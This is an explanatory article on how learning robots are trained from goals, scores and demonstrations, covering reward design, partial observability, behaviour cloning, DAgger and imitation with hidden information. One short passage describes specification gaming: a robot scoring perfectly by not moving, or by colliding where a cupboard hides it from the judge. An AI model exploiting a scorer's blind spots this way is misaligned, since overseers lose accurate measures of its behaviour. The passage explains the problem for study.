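# Telling a learning robot what to do: abstract goals, worked examples, and the gap between the designer's view and the robot's

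## Two ways to instruct a learning robot and two ways to describe what it does

A learning robot has a controller that changes with training. The controller contains a policy, a rule that determines what the robot does based on what it senses. In a very simple robot, the policy can be a lookup table. More often it is a neural network, a web of small computing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections.

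A designer can train a robot by supplying the right action for each of many situations, or by stating a goal and scoring what the robot does. Engineers have used both methods for decades, sometimes on the same machine. A difficulty with both is that the designer watches from outside and sees a robot, a wall and a gap between them, while the robot has only its sensor readings and motor commands.

### A table of actions, or a score

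A hypothetical wheeled robot is simple enough to write out in full. Its only sensors are two switches, one in its front bumper and one in its rear bumper. Once a second it reads the switches and carries out one of seven actions: stop, or drive ten centimetres forward or backward, either straight, curving left or curving right. The designer wants it to roam a room without hitting the walls, and writes this table.

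| Front switch | Rear switch | Action |
|---|---|---|
| open | open | forward, straight |
| pressed | open | backward, straight |
| open | pressed | forward, straight |
| pressed | pressed | stop |

Each row is an input-output example that pairs a sensor reading with the action the robot should take. Two switches allow four readings, so the table covers everything this robot can sense.

Each row of the table looks sensible on its own, but when a robot facing a wall follows the rows in sequence, it drives forward, touches the wall, backs off ten centimetres, reads two open switches and drives forward again, thirty times a minute until the battery runs out. The designer can fix this by changing the second action to "backward, curving left", so that each retreat leaves the robot pointing in a new direction. Curving right would work just as well, but the table lists only one action per row, so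 a training procedure that compares a network's output with the table will count it as an error.

Tables also grow quickly. Adding two light sensors with ten levels each turns the four rows into 400, and a camera with only 100 black-or-white dots has more than 10^30 possible pictures, too many to list. In practice the designer collects a sample of rows, often from a demonstration (a recorded run of the task by a person or another controller), and relies on the network to produce similar actions for similar readings.

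The alternative is to specify no actions and subtract one point for each contact. That −1 is evaluative feedback, which rates an action or result without specifying what the robot should have done. The score depends entirely on what the robot tried, whereas a row of the table holds the same correct action regardless. When the robot drives into the wall and loses a point, the score gives it no basis for choosing among the six other actions.

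A learner in this position has to experiment. According to Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that works from such scores), the system must try alternatives, compare the evaluations that follow, and have some mechanism that steers it toward the better alternatives. He also notes that actions can have delayed effects. If the invented robot had a wide turning circle, it might make a collision certain three seconds before impact, but the −1 would arrive with its last action. Working out which earlier decisions deserve the blame is known as the credit-assignment problem.

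A score is called reward or fitness, depending on when it is given. Reward is numerical evaluative feedback given during learning, typically after each action. Older papers call negative reward punishment. Fitness, used in artificial evolution, is a single score for a controller's whole trial, so individual actions are not scored. A program might generate fifty random tables for the invented robot, run each for five minutes, count the contacts, discard the worst tables and copy the best with small random changes to make the next fifty. With four readings and seven actions there are 7^4 = 2,401 possible tables, so a designer could test them all, but with 400 readings there are 7^400, and some kind of guided search is necessary.

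Meeden (1996), in *An incremental approach to developing intelligent neural network controllers for robots*, observed that people typically define robot problems by abstract goals, such as remaining viable for as long as possible, and seldom by pairs of perception and action. Explicit guidance for each moment is therefore usually missing, which is the case for scoring a robot's actions instead of writing a table of correct ones. For example, a robot that has just bumped into a wall should earn a reward for any action that moves it away and clears its sensors, and punishment for any that keeps it pressed against the wall. There may be no single right action, and if there is one, the designer may not know it beforehand. Her doctoral thesis, *Towards Planning* (Meeden, 1994), compares the robot to an industrial plant because in both, the abstract goal of using resources efficiently is "not directly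 relevant to the moment-to-moment decisions".

This seems hard to dispute as a remark about how people state tasks, but it is weaker as a claim about what guidance they could give. A person with a remote control can steer the invented robot around the room, producing a suitable action every second, without being able to write down the rule. Meeden mentions such a case, a network that Pomerleau trained to drive a large vehicle, partly on data from a human driver. Moment-to-moment guidance is scarce mainly when nobody can do the task by operating the robot itself.

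### Three meanings of "goal"

The word "goal" can refer to what the designer wants, the score used in training, or a signal the robot receives while it works. Arguments about robots go wrong when people confuse these meanings.

The designer of the invented robot wants it to roam without collisions, and the robot loses a point for each contact. A robot that never moves gets the best possible score, as does one that drives in a tight circle in the middle of the floor, though neither roams. Meeden, who trained a toy car to seek and avoid a light, prevented the first of these behaviors by punishing the car for standing still as well as for touching walls.

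The signal becomes necessary when a robot has more than one thing to do. Suppose the room now contains a lamp and the invented robot has light sensors, and suppose the designer wants it to approach the lamp in the morning and keep away from it in the afternoon. A change in the scoring cannot tell the robot which half of the day it is, because the score arrives after the action. The policy needs a goal input, a signal or instruction that reaches it along with the sensor readings and indicates which goal now applies. Meeden's network had one extra input unit for this purpose, set to +1 for seeking the light and −1 for avoiding it. (In newer robots a typed sentence can do the same job.)

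Rewards in her experiments were also positive or negative numbers, which makes the two easy to confuse. A negative goal input meant that the car should now avoid the light, and it carried no verdict on anything the car had done. A negative reward was such a verdict and carried no instruction. Meeden adapted a scheme from Waltz, another AI researcher, that keeps them on opposite sides of an arrow:

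state + goal → action + evaluation

The +1 means nothing to an untrained network. It gains meaning during training, when approaching the light brings reward if the input is +1 and punishment if it is −1, and the network's connections change accordingly. A robot with one fixed task doesn't need a goal input, but it still needs a score or some examples, and its designer still has a goal in mind.

### The onlooker's account and the robot's

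The invented robot's first table has no row for attacking, and its row for frontal contact makes the robot back off. A visitor who watched the robot run on this table would still say that it was attacking the wall.

Nolfi (1996), in *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, names the two accounts with terms he credits to Sharkey and Heemskerk. A distal description uses an onlooker's words, such as "approach" or "avoid", to describe the result of a whole sequence of sensing and acting. A proximal description gives the robot's motor response to each sensor reading. The four-row table is the complete proximal description of the invented robot.

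Keijzer (1998), in *Some Armchair Worries about Wheeled Behavior*, traces the terms "proximal" and "distal" to two psychologists. Fritz Heider distinguished an organism's near environment from its far one in the 1920s, and Egon Brunswik called the stimulation that reaches the sense organs proximal and the objects or events behind it distal. To explain why people slide into distal language, Keijzer cites an experiment by Vallacher and Wegner in which people drank coffee and described what they were doing. Those with a normal cup gave answers like "getting energized", while those with an unwieldy cup of about 500 grams gave answers like "lifting a cup to my lips". People apparently switch to the lower-level description when the action stops going smoothly. The subjects were describing their own actions, and it was Keijzer who extended the result to researchers who study animals and robots,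 but the extension is plausible.

Nolfi points out that a distal description depends on the robot's surroundings, sensors and motors as well as its controller. The mended table, with its backward curve to the left, leads to different descriptions in different conditions, even though none of its rows change. In an empty hall, the robot crosses the floor repeatedly, and a visitor says that it is exploring. In a corridor barely wider than its body, it moves back and forth, and the visitor says that it is stuck. If the front switch is fitted with a thirty-centimetre whisker, the robot turns before its body reaches the wall, so it "avoids" walls. If there are cardboard boxes on the floor that are too light to press the switch, the robot pushes them along as if it were tidying up.

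At the far end of this range is the passive dynamic walker, a machine that walks down a slope without motors or any control. Pfeifer and Gomez describe it in *Interacting with the real world*. Its wide, shaped feet guide its sideways motion, soft heels steady it as each foot lands, and swinging arms offset the twist from the legs. "It walks" is a true distal description of the device only on slopes of certain angles. Pfeifer and Gomez conclude that behaviour always results from an interaction between a system and its environment, and cannot be reduced to the system's internal mechanism.

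Confusing these viewpoints is called the frame-of-reference problem. Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, distinguished between the designer's preconceptions about the world, the dynamics between robot and environment, and the patterns that an observer later describes. He recommended asking whether a given representation belongs to the robot, the designer or the observer. One of his cases is AARON, a program by the artist Harold Cohen that drew people standing in a garden. Viewers saw depth in the pictures, but the program had followed two-dimensional rules, such as finding enough space on the sheet.

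Pfeifer and Scheier (1999), in the chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science*, apply the same caution to the word "task". A designer who gives a robot the task of mowing a soccer field wants the grass kept short, but has specified a method instead of that result because no other method came to mind. The chapter also describes a man leaving a cafeteria. A friend watching him can say that he avoids a chair and heads for the exit, or that he moves his left leg and then his right. The friend chooses how to divide the behaviour, and neither division shows that the man has an internal module for each segment. Nolfi suspected something similar about robots, and tested it by comparing a designer's division of a task with one that artificial evolution produced. Pfeifer and Scheier admit that the distinction between a task and the behaviour that achieves it often makes little practical difference. It can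 matter a great deal for a learning robot, because training has to work through sensor readings and motor commands, however the designer described the task.

A score leaves the robot's actions open, but it still reflects the designer's viewpoint. Meeden favours neural networks partly because they let the demands of the task shape the controller more than the designer's biases do. Clancey's argument counts against a strong version of this claim. He held that even the robots of his day that worked without a full map of the world embodied their designers' ways of dividing it up. A rule that deducts one point per contact does so too, because "contact" is the designer's category. If the front switch registers the contacts, a robot that scrapes its side along the wall for a full minute loses no points. Meeden's thesis takes the milder view, which seems right, that nobody can eliminate bias completely,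 that it often helps learning, and that researchers should state it openly so that others can judge its effect.

### Different places, identical readings

The invented robot reads two open switches both in the middle of the room and when it has just backed off to ten centimetres from the wall. It should drive on in the middle of the room but turn near the wall. A policy that uses only the current reading has to treat the two places alike, however long the training lasts and whether the designer supplies actions or scores. The backward curve in the mended table worked around this by making "forward, straight" tolerable in both places, but the robot still could not tell them apart.

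This is partial observability, in which the observations of an agent or a judge leave out something that matters to the task. Every sensor leaves things out, but some omissions don't matter. The invented robot also cannot sense the colour of the wall, but it doesn't need to in order to roam the room. Keijzer reports, in Brunswik's terms, that similar proximal patterns can come from different distal states, and that one distal state can produce very different proximal patterns.

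Memory sometimes helps, as Meeden shows with sequences of digits in which a network has to predict the next one. In 1 2 3 4 5, repeated without end, a 2 always leads to a 3, so the current digit is enough. In 1 2 3 4 5 1 3 5 2 4, a 2 leads to a 3 if a 1 came before it and to a 4 if a 5 did, so the network must retain one earlier digit. In 1 2 3 1 2 4 1 2 5 5, the pair 1 2 can lead to a 3, a 4 or a 5, so the network must also retain the digit before the pair. The invented robot resembles the second case. If it could retain its previous reading, "front switch pressed a second ago" would distinguish the spot near the wall from the middle of the room. But the robot can only remember what it has sensed. If someone sets it down ten centimetres from a wall and switches it on, it has no earlier reading to use. It needs a sensor with a longer reach, or it has to move to get more readings. Nolfi notes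 that robots partly determine their own stimuli by moving.

Similar sensor readings pose a milder problem than identical ones. Nolfi's robot had to approach small objects and avoid walls, although its infrared sensors gave only slightly different values for the two. Training had to make this small difference in input produce a large difference in action. That may be hard to learn, but a robot without memory cannot learn to respond differently to identical readings at all.

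The definition mentions a judge because the scorer can lack information too. Suppose a person in the doorway counts the invented robot's collisions by eye, but a cupboard hides one corner of the room. Collisions in that corner don't lower the score, so a robot that spends its day bumping into things behind the cupboard gets a perfect score.

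## Learning to drive from recorded examples

The driving network that Meeden mentioned was ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted Chevy van called the Navlab. Pomerleau explains in *ALVINN* that the first version learned from simulated pictures of roads. These took hours of computing to generate, and a network trained only on gentle bends went wrong on a real road with a sharp one. Pomerleau then had the network learn from a person driving the van. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) reports that a network trained this way learned to steer in under five minutes and could drive the van at up to 20 miles per hour.

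The network's input is a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, or 960 numbers. These feed five hidden units (units between input and output), which feed a row of 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. While the person drives, each image and the person's steering direction form an input-output example, and the training procedure adjusts the connections to bring the network's output closer to the driver's choice.

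Pomerleau's target output was a hump of activity centred on the driver's direction, rather than one active unit with the rest silent. A unit at a distance of d units from that direction had a target of e^(−d²/10). If the driver's direction falls midway between two units, both have a target of 0.98, their outer neighbours 0.80 and the next pair 0.54. A near miss therefore counts as a smaller error than a large one, a distinction that the table for the invented two-switch robot could not represent.

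### Pictures that a good driver never produces

A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no views from a van that has drifted toward the edge and no examples of how to steer back. Pomerleau saw that the network would need both, because it would sometimes stray when it drove alone.

He created the missing examples with software that shifted every camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres. The software moved the near ground at the bottom of the picture more than the distant ground at the top. Each image became 15, and in 14 of them the van appeared to be off course by up to 1.75 metres. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a variant with random shifts of up to 1.25 metres and rotations of up to six degrees.

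Each altered picture also needed an altered steering direction. Pomerleau assumed that the correct direction would bring the van to the point the driver was already steering toward, a fixed distance ahead. If that point were, for illustration, 20 metres ahead on a straight road, a van displaced one metre to the right would have to aim about three degrees left. Pomerleau calculated this direction geometrically, using the camera's known position above the ground, rather than recording it from the driver.

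A second problem was that a network would lose what it had learned about bends after receiving hundreds of similar images from a long straight stretch. Pomerleau kept a store of 200 examples and replaced 15 of them whenever a new image arrived. He replaced the ten on which the network had the lowest error, plus five chosen at random to keep the driver's momentary slips from building up in the store. After about 50 rounds, with the driver going at four miles per hour, the network could take over. Separate networks drove on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, for up to half a mile each. Neither article compares networks trained with and without the shifted images, so the size of their effect is unclear.

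One network drove well in one direction along a dirt road with a ditch on its right, but swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on the left. Pomerleau examined the network's hidden units and found only weak detectors for the road, which stood out poorly from its surroundings. The network steered mainly by the position of the ditch. An onlooker on the outward trip would have said that the van was following the road, and so would the driver whose steering it copied, but the driver's examples were equally consistent with keeping the ditch in one part of the image.

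### How small errors grow

Researchers now call this kind of training behaviour cloning. Its main weakness is that a driving policy's outputs affect its later inputs, whereas a spam filter's mistake on one message doesn't change the next. If a network steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from a position it has trained on less, so its next command is likely to be worse.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a theorem by Ross and Bagnell that limits the damage. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert reaches. Then:

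cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

With an error rate of 0.0001 and runs of 1,000 steps, T²ε is 100, ignoring constants. A policy that always stayed in situations the expert had encountered would average 0.1 mistakes per run.

The total penalty can grow with the square of the run's length because one mistake can spoil every step after it. At each step, the policy has about an ε chance of making its first mistake. In the worst case it never recovers, and a mistake at step t adds a full point for each of the T − t remaining steps. Over the whole run this comes to about T²ε/2, or 50 points in the example. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction problem by Kääriäinen in which a predictor must work from its own previous outputs. His formula gives about 47 mistakes for the same error rate and length. Quadratic growth is therefore possible, but only in tasks where one mistake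 has lasting consequences, and a van in a wide lane can often recover.

### DAgger, step by step

Pomerleau could calculate the right steering for a displaced van because the geometry was simple. Ross and colleagues proposed a more general remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects examples in the situations the robot gets itself into.

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recorded examples.
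2. That policy controls the robot. For each situation the robot reaches, the expert supplies the action that would have been right, but the robot does not carry it out.
3. The learner adds these new examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

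In an optional version, the expert controls the robot part of the time in step 2, and less often with each round.

The guarantee for DAgger has a different form:

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + uTε′ + a constant

Here u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can quickly undo any mistake, u stays small however long the run is, and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. With u = 1 and the earlier figures, uTε′ is 0.1, again omitting constants. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, u is about 1,000 and uTε′ is again 100.

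Comparing 100 with 0.1 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because the two error rates refer to different situations. The ε in the first bound is the rate of disagreement with the expert in situations the expert reaches. The ε′ in the second is the average error of the best single policy over all the situations that the learner's successive policies reached, including ones from which it is hard to recover, so it may well be larger. The theorem also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, far more than any of the experiments below used.

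Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Behaviour cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and stopped falling after 15.

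In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often left Mario pressed against an obstacle, a position that never occurred in the program's runs. DAgger added that position to the training data, but when the policy alone controlled the early rounds, too much of the data showed Mario stuck in one place. Letting the expert control half the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on slightly raised the average distance Mario travelled, from 2,980 to 3,030, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

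### Labelling someone else's mistakes

DAgger assumes that an expert can name the right action for a situation somebody else created. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, tried this with a human pilot and a 420-gram drone flying through woods with one forward camera. The policy controlled only the drone's sideways velocity. As the drone flew, the pilot moved a joystick to show what it should be doing, but the joystick had no effect on the flight.

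The pilot could easily tell which way to turn, but found it hard to judge how sharply without seeing the drone respond, and often turned too far. The policy copied these exaggerated turns, and its performance could then degrade quickly. Ross and colleagues added a line to the camera picture that showed roughly where the current command would take the drone. The pilot also reacted late when the drone did something unexpected, so they collected the commands after the flights, while replaying the footage at a third of normal speed. They report that the line improved the pilot's commands, but they did not measure how accurate the commands were with or without either aid.

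Even so, after three rounds in an indoor arena with artificial trees, the pilot no longer had to intervene. In a park with about one tree per 12 by 12 metres, the drone flew about 50 metres between failures, while the pilot had flown more than 220 metres without one. In a denser forest the figures were about 40 metres for the drone and 80 for the pilot.

Some of the remaining crashes would have happened even with better labels. In the park, 29.3 per cent of the failures came from the camera's narrow field of view. The drone would turn away from one tree, then turn back when a second came into view and hit the first one sideways. This is partial observability again, since the image does not show a tree just outside the frame. Ross and colleagues suggest a wider view or some memory of recent images.

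Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) compared the two ways of collecting examples in a pilot study with ten people, reported in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. Each person taught a robot to push one object clear of a cluster on a table, once by steering the robot through the task and once by labelling the robot's own attempts, as DAgger requires. With 60 runs, the policies from steering succeeded 60 per cent of the time and those from labelling 40 per cent, a statistically significant difference. Laskey and colleagues concluded that people had trouble giving labels after the fact. In its early attempts, the robot also spent much of its time in parts of the table that a competent policy would never visit.

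A simulation helps separate these explanations. Laskey and colleagues generated 100 grid worlds of 15 by 15 squares, each with one goal and scattered penalty squares. The expert was a program that knew the best move from every square. DAgger did better when the learner could represent only simple policies. When the learner was a decision tree up to 100 levels deep, which could represent the expert's policy, both methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate. They still improved at similar rates when the simulation randomly scrambled labels with a probability of 0.3. This suggests that bad labels hurt people's results more than the choice of situations did, but random scrambling understates the harm human error can do, because random mistakes average out over enough examples while consistent ones, such as a pilot's habit of turning too far, do not.

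### Taking over in the middle of a run

Ross and colleagues also allowed emergency landings and let the drone pilot take the controls to prevent crashes. They therefore collected no data from the last moments before a collision, although DAgger calls for labels there too. In their view, the guarantee still holds as long as the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region.

A takeover avoids both of the pilot's labelling problems, since the person's commands move the machine and their effects are visible at once. But the recorded correction starts where the person stepped in, so the earlier decisions that led to the trouble get no label, and finding them is the credit-assignment problem again. When people step in also depends on how alert or nervous they are.

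A person can correct a robot arm's motion by taking hold of the arm and pushing it. In *Robot See, Robot Do*, Mehta (2025) combines such corrections with full demonstrations and people's rankings of the robot's attempts. The method trains a reward model, a network that scores the robot's motion, to rate what the person did above slight variations of it. The robot then searches for a motion with a high score, rather than copying the corrected motion step by step. Fifteen people each taught an arm one of three tasks, and on every task the learned motion was closer to the ideal than those produced by at least two rival methods.

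The robot still has to interpret a push. In one of Mehta's examples, an arm carries a cup near a laptop, and the person may or may not want it to avoid carrying the cup over the laptop. Under the original learning rule, two nearly identical pushes could lead the robot to opposite conclusions. Mehta changed the rule so that the robot infers the same goal from similar pushes. This makes it less sensitive to clumsy pushes, provided the designer has anticipated the goals a person might have.

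### How many recordings are enough

All this correcting takes a lot of work, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question whether it is necessary in principle. Ross and Bagnell's theorem takes the error rate as given, whereas Foster and colleagues ask how many recorded runs a learner needs to come close to the expert. In the older analysis, that number grows with the square of the run length, which means on the order of a million recordings for runs of 1,000 steps, multiplied by a factor for the variety of policies the learner chooses among. In their new analysis, the number grows linearly, which reduces the million to a thousand.

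A simple case shows why one factor of T disappears. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner discards every candidate policy that departs from the expert anywhere in any recorded run. If there are 500 recordings, a candidate that departs in one run out of a hundred has less than a one per cent chance of being kept. The remaining candidates therefore depart in only a small share of runs, and a departure can at worst spoil the whole run and lose T points. This argument counts spoiled runs, so it multiplies by T once, whereas the older argument counted wrong steps and multiplied by T twice.

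Foster and colleagues prove their result for training with the logarithmic loss, which is −log p when the policy gives probability p to the expert's action. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 6.9 for a probability of 0.001. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, a method that consults the expert during learning cannot improve on this result, even in easy environments. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not widen with longer runs once they had put the scores on a common scale.

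The result depends on conditions that a designer can only partly check. The learner must use one policy for every step of the run, and the set of policies it chooses from must include the expert's. This is impossible if the expert acts on information that the robot's sensors do not supply. The expert must also be consistent. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert's actions vary at random and every step can earn points, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, although a condition similar to recoverability restores linear growth. A person who passes a tree sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right is closer to a random expert than to a consistent one.

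The theory fits the experiments better than it first seems to. The kart and the drone both used linear controllers, which compute a weighted sum of image features and could hardly reproduce a person's steering. Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger's advantage disappeared once the learner could represent the expert's policy, so its early successes may be due in large part to the weak learners of the time. Foster and colleagues still expect cloned policies to be unstable in practice, but think the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

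Mehta still treats the drift into unfamiliar situations as an open problem for imitation learning. He proposes Stable-BC for cases where no human is available to correct the robot. It changes the training so that the policy tends to steer back toward the demonstrated behaviour after a small deviation. Pomerleau's shifted images had the same purpose, but Stable-BC needs no additional data.

### A crude controller as the teacher

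Every method so far depends on an expert who can do the task well. In *Learning from Innate Behaviors* (1993), Sharkey noted that robot researchers had neglected learning from examples because they believed the designer must calculate the correct motor command for every move. He replied that a rough controller could supply the examples, and a network trained on them might outperform the controller. (The printed date must be wrong, since the article cites work from 1997.)

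His robot was a Nomad 200, a 60-kilogram cylinder on wheels, with seven pairs of sonar and infrared sensors facing forward. The hand-coded controller treated obstacles as repelling forces. It added up the reciprocals of the sensors' distance readings on each side, giving more weight to the sensors that pointed straight ahead. It then turned the robot away from the side with the larger total, and slowed it as the overall total rose. The robot occasionally hit things in irregular corners, or caught its bumper on one obstacle while avoiding another.

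Sharkey let this controller drive the real robot around a laboratory pen for 2,000 cycles of sensing and acting, about five minutes, and recorded its readings and commands. He deleted the sequences that led to collisions and used the rest to train a network with only three hidden units. He chose a small network because it could not reproduce every jerk in the recordings and would have to learn a smoother rule, much as a simple curve passes between scattered points.

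A second network learned to drive to a goal from 66 examples that Sharkey generated with another hand-coded formula. He combined the two networks with a switch that gave control to the avoidance network whenever an obstacle came within 15 inches. Finally, he recorded the pair driving the robot and trained a single network on the recordings to do both jobs without a switch.

For convenience, he ran the comparisons in a simulator. He measured the cycles needed to finish, the distance travelled, the average sensor reading (a rough measure of clearance) and the distance covered per cycle, which he called smoothness because a robot that keeps rotating on the spot scores badly on it. In the first tests, the robot only had to avoid obstacles for a fixed 1,000 cycles. The network travelled 57 feet in the simpler room, compared with 46 for its teacher, and 84 feet in a more cluttered room, compared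 with 64. The teacher went slightly further when the obstacles were removed, so the network's advantage came from how it handled obstacles. In the later tests, the robot had to visit several goals, and the table gives the average number of cycles it needed.

| Simulated room | Hand-coded controller | Two networks | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| laboratory-sized | 934 | 857 | 750 |
| larger and cluttered | 1,893 | 1,607 | 1,345 |
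| larger, with harder turns | 3,208 | 2,834 | 2,409 |

The single network also kept the greatest clearance in all three rooms, and it bumped into things twice, compared with eight times for the pair and 20 for the hand-coded controller. The extra clearance made its route longer in the hardest room, 158 feet against 138. Sharkey gave a point for each pairwise win and half a point for a tie, and the totals out of 24 were 18.5 for the single network, 12 for the pair and 5.5 for the hand-coded controller. He tested one selected network of each kind over many runs, so his statistics apply to those particular networks and are weaker evidence of how often the training would produce equally good ones.

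Sharkey's explanation is that the network extracts the regular part of its teacher's behaviour and drops the noise. The teacher's clumsiness may also have helped in a way he did not test. A controller that often gets too close to obstacles and backs away produces many examples of recovery, which Pomerleau's careful driver never gave. Deleting the collisions then left mostly successful recoveries. Sharkey had to write a rule that was right often enough and recognise a collision as a failure, but he didn't have to calculate the right command for each reading.

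## Demonstrators who know what the robot cannot see

A recorded demonstration contains the robot's sensor readings and the demonstrator's actions, but it may leave out the reason for those actions. An operator might close the gripper after seeing from the side that it is in the right place, while the recording contains only a blocked view from the front, so the gripper appears to close for no reason. Researchers call this problem expert–learner observation mismatch. The example comes from *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), in which the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team studies what goes wrong when people collect robot demonstrations on a large scale. The team built a small experiment to measure the effect of the mismatch.

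### A block outside the camera's view

A two-armed robot has to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere, using whichever hand is nearer. The block starts outside the robot's field of view. The team had operators demonstrate the task by remote control in three ways. In the first, the operator stood in the scene, could see the block directly, and reached for it at once with the nearer hand. In the second, the operator shared the robot's view but already knew where the block was, and also reached at once. In the third, the operator made the robot lean over and look, found the block in the camera image, and only then chose a hand.

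The team fine-tuned π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on each set of recordings and ran each resulting policy 30 times.

| How the operator demonstrated | Correct hand | Block picked up and placed |
|---|---|---|
| saw the block directly | 50% | 33% |
| shared the robot's view but knew the position | 53% | 40% |
| had the robot look first | 100% | 60% |

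Without the look, the policies chose the correct hand about as often as a coin toss would. Looking improved this by 47 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 64 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence on picking and placing is weaker, because the success rates of 60 per cent with the look and 40 per cent without it represent only 18 and 12 successes in 30 trials each. If a pick with the wrong hand counts as a failure, the policy from the shared-view recordings succeeded in 12 of the 16 trials in which it chose correctly, compared with 18 of 30 for the policy that looked, so there is no sign that looking improved the grasp itself.

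Giving the operator the robot's view made almost no difference to the choice of hand, because the operator still knew where the block was. The team did not test an operator who sees the block directly but has the robot look anyway. Recordings of that would probably work too, since they would show the block before the choice. The experiment covers one task and one type of policy, and the team cautions that the size of the effects may differ elsewhere.

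### Copying an average

Let o be everything the robot observes, including anything it remembers, and let h be the hidden fact, here the side the block is on. The demonstrator takes action a with probability π_E(a | o, h). A policy that copies the demonstrations as well as possible from o alone will take it with probability:

π(a | o) = Σ_h P(h | o) × π_E(a | o, h)

The policy averages the demonstrator's behaviour over all the situations that the robot cannot tell apart, weighting each by how likely it is. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a weighted average of this form to calculate what a model of an expert will do when the model lacks a fact the expert had.

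If the block is on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the operator always uses the nearer hand, the probability of using the left hand is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. More recordings only make the estimate of this probability more precise. The operator's consistent choice looks random to the robot because its readings don't show where the block is. Foster and colleagues' result on the number of recordings needed does not cover this case.

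Always using the hand that is more often correct is a better way to guess than copying the average. If the block were on the left in 80 per cent of runs, always using the left hand would be right in 80 per cent of them. The copying policy would use its left hand 80 per cent of the time wherever the block was, so it would be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of runs.

The result is worse when the policy outputs a single number and training penalises the squared error, because the best output is then the mean of the recorded actions given the observation, E[a | o]. If the operator reached 30 centimetres left in half the recordings and 30 centimetres right in the other half, the policy would reach for the bare table in between.

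Maniformer applies the same formula when the hidden fact is which robot made the recording. Two robots with differently calibrated joint sensors might record the same posture as 30 and 34 degrees. If both values are equally common in the data, a policy trained on squared error outputs 32 degrees, which is wrong for both robots. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, can generate values near 30 or 34 rather than 32. But it still has no information about which value is right for the robot it controls, just as it would have none about the block.

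### The policy's own movement as false evidence

Giving the policy a memory to fix this can create a new error. Suppose the robot, which cannot see the block, happens to move its left hand first. The policy's memory now contains that movement, which occurred in the recordings only when the block was on the left. A policy trained to predict the operator's next action from the history will therefore continue as if the block were on the left.

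The inference would be correct if the operator had made the movement, since the operator knew where the block was. The policy moved at random, so its movement carries no information about the block. Ortega and colleagues write do(a) for an action that the policy chose itself, and the two cases are:

the operator moved the left hand: P(block on the left | a) = 1

the policy moved the left hand: P(block on the left | do(a)) = 0.5

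They call the error self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model that imitates an expert who knows where the prize is will open a box at random, then predict with certainty that the prize is inside.

The robot may not notice its mistake even when the hand finds nothing, and a second example by Ortega and colleagues shows why. A gambling machine has five levers. The best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. For a policy that copies the expert without this information, each lever starts with a 20 per cent chance of being the best.

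Suppose the policy pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. A poor lever is three times as likely as the best one to give nothing, so the estimated chance that lever 3 is best should fall from 20 per cent to about 8. But the expert pulls the best lever six times as often as any particular poor one, so if the policy treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull also counts as evidence that lever 3 is best. The factor of six outweighs the factor of three, so the estimate rises to 33 per cent and the policy becomes more likely to pull lever 3 again, even though the pull failed.

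Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. With the faulty calculation, the policy settled on a poor lever in two of the three runs. When it treated only the payouts as evidence, and not its own pulls, it ended up pulling mostly the best lever in all three.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) examined a similar five-option problem over 2,000 steps, varying how often the expert erred and how reliable the feedback was. The correct calculation matched the expert whenever the feedback was at all informative. The faulty one matched the expert in some settings, but in others it repeated its first choice indefinitely and was right only one time in five. A small change in either error rate could switch it from one outcome to the other. The faulty calculation worked in a wider range of settings when the expert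 made more mistakes. Swamy and colleagues explain that a less accurate expert's recordings look more like the learner's own runs. In the lever example, a less accurate expert would also shrink the factor of six.

Both groups calculated these policies from formulas rather than training networks on recordings, so their results show what perfect copying would do, but not how often real networks behave this way. Swamy and colleagues do cite several driving systems that got stuck repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration command.

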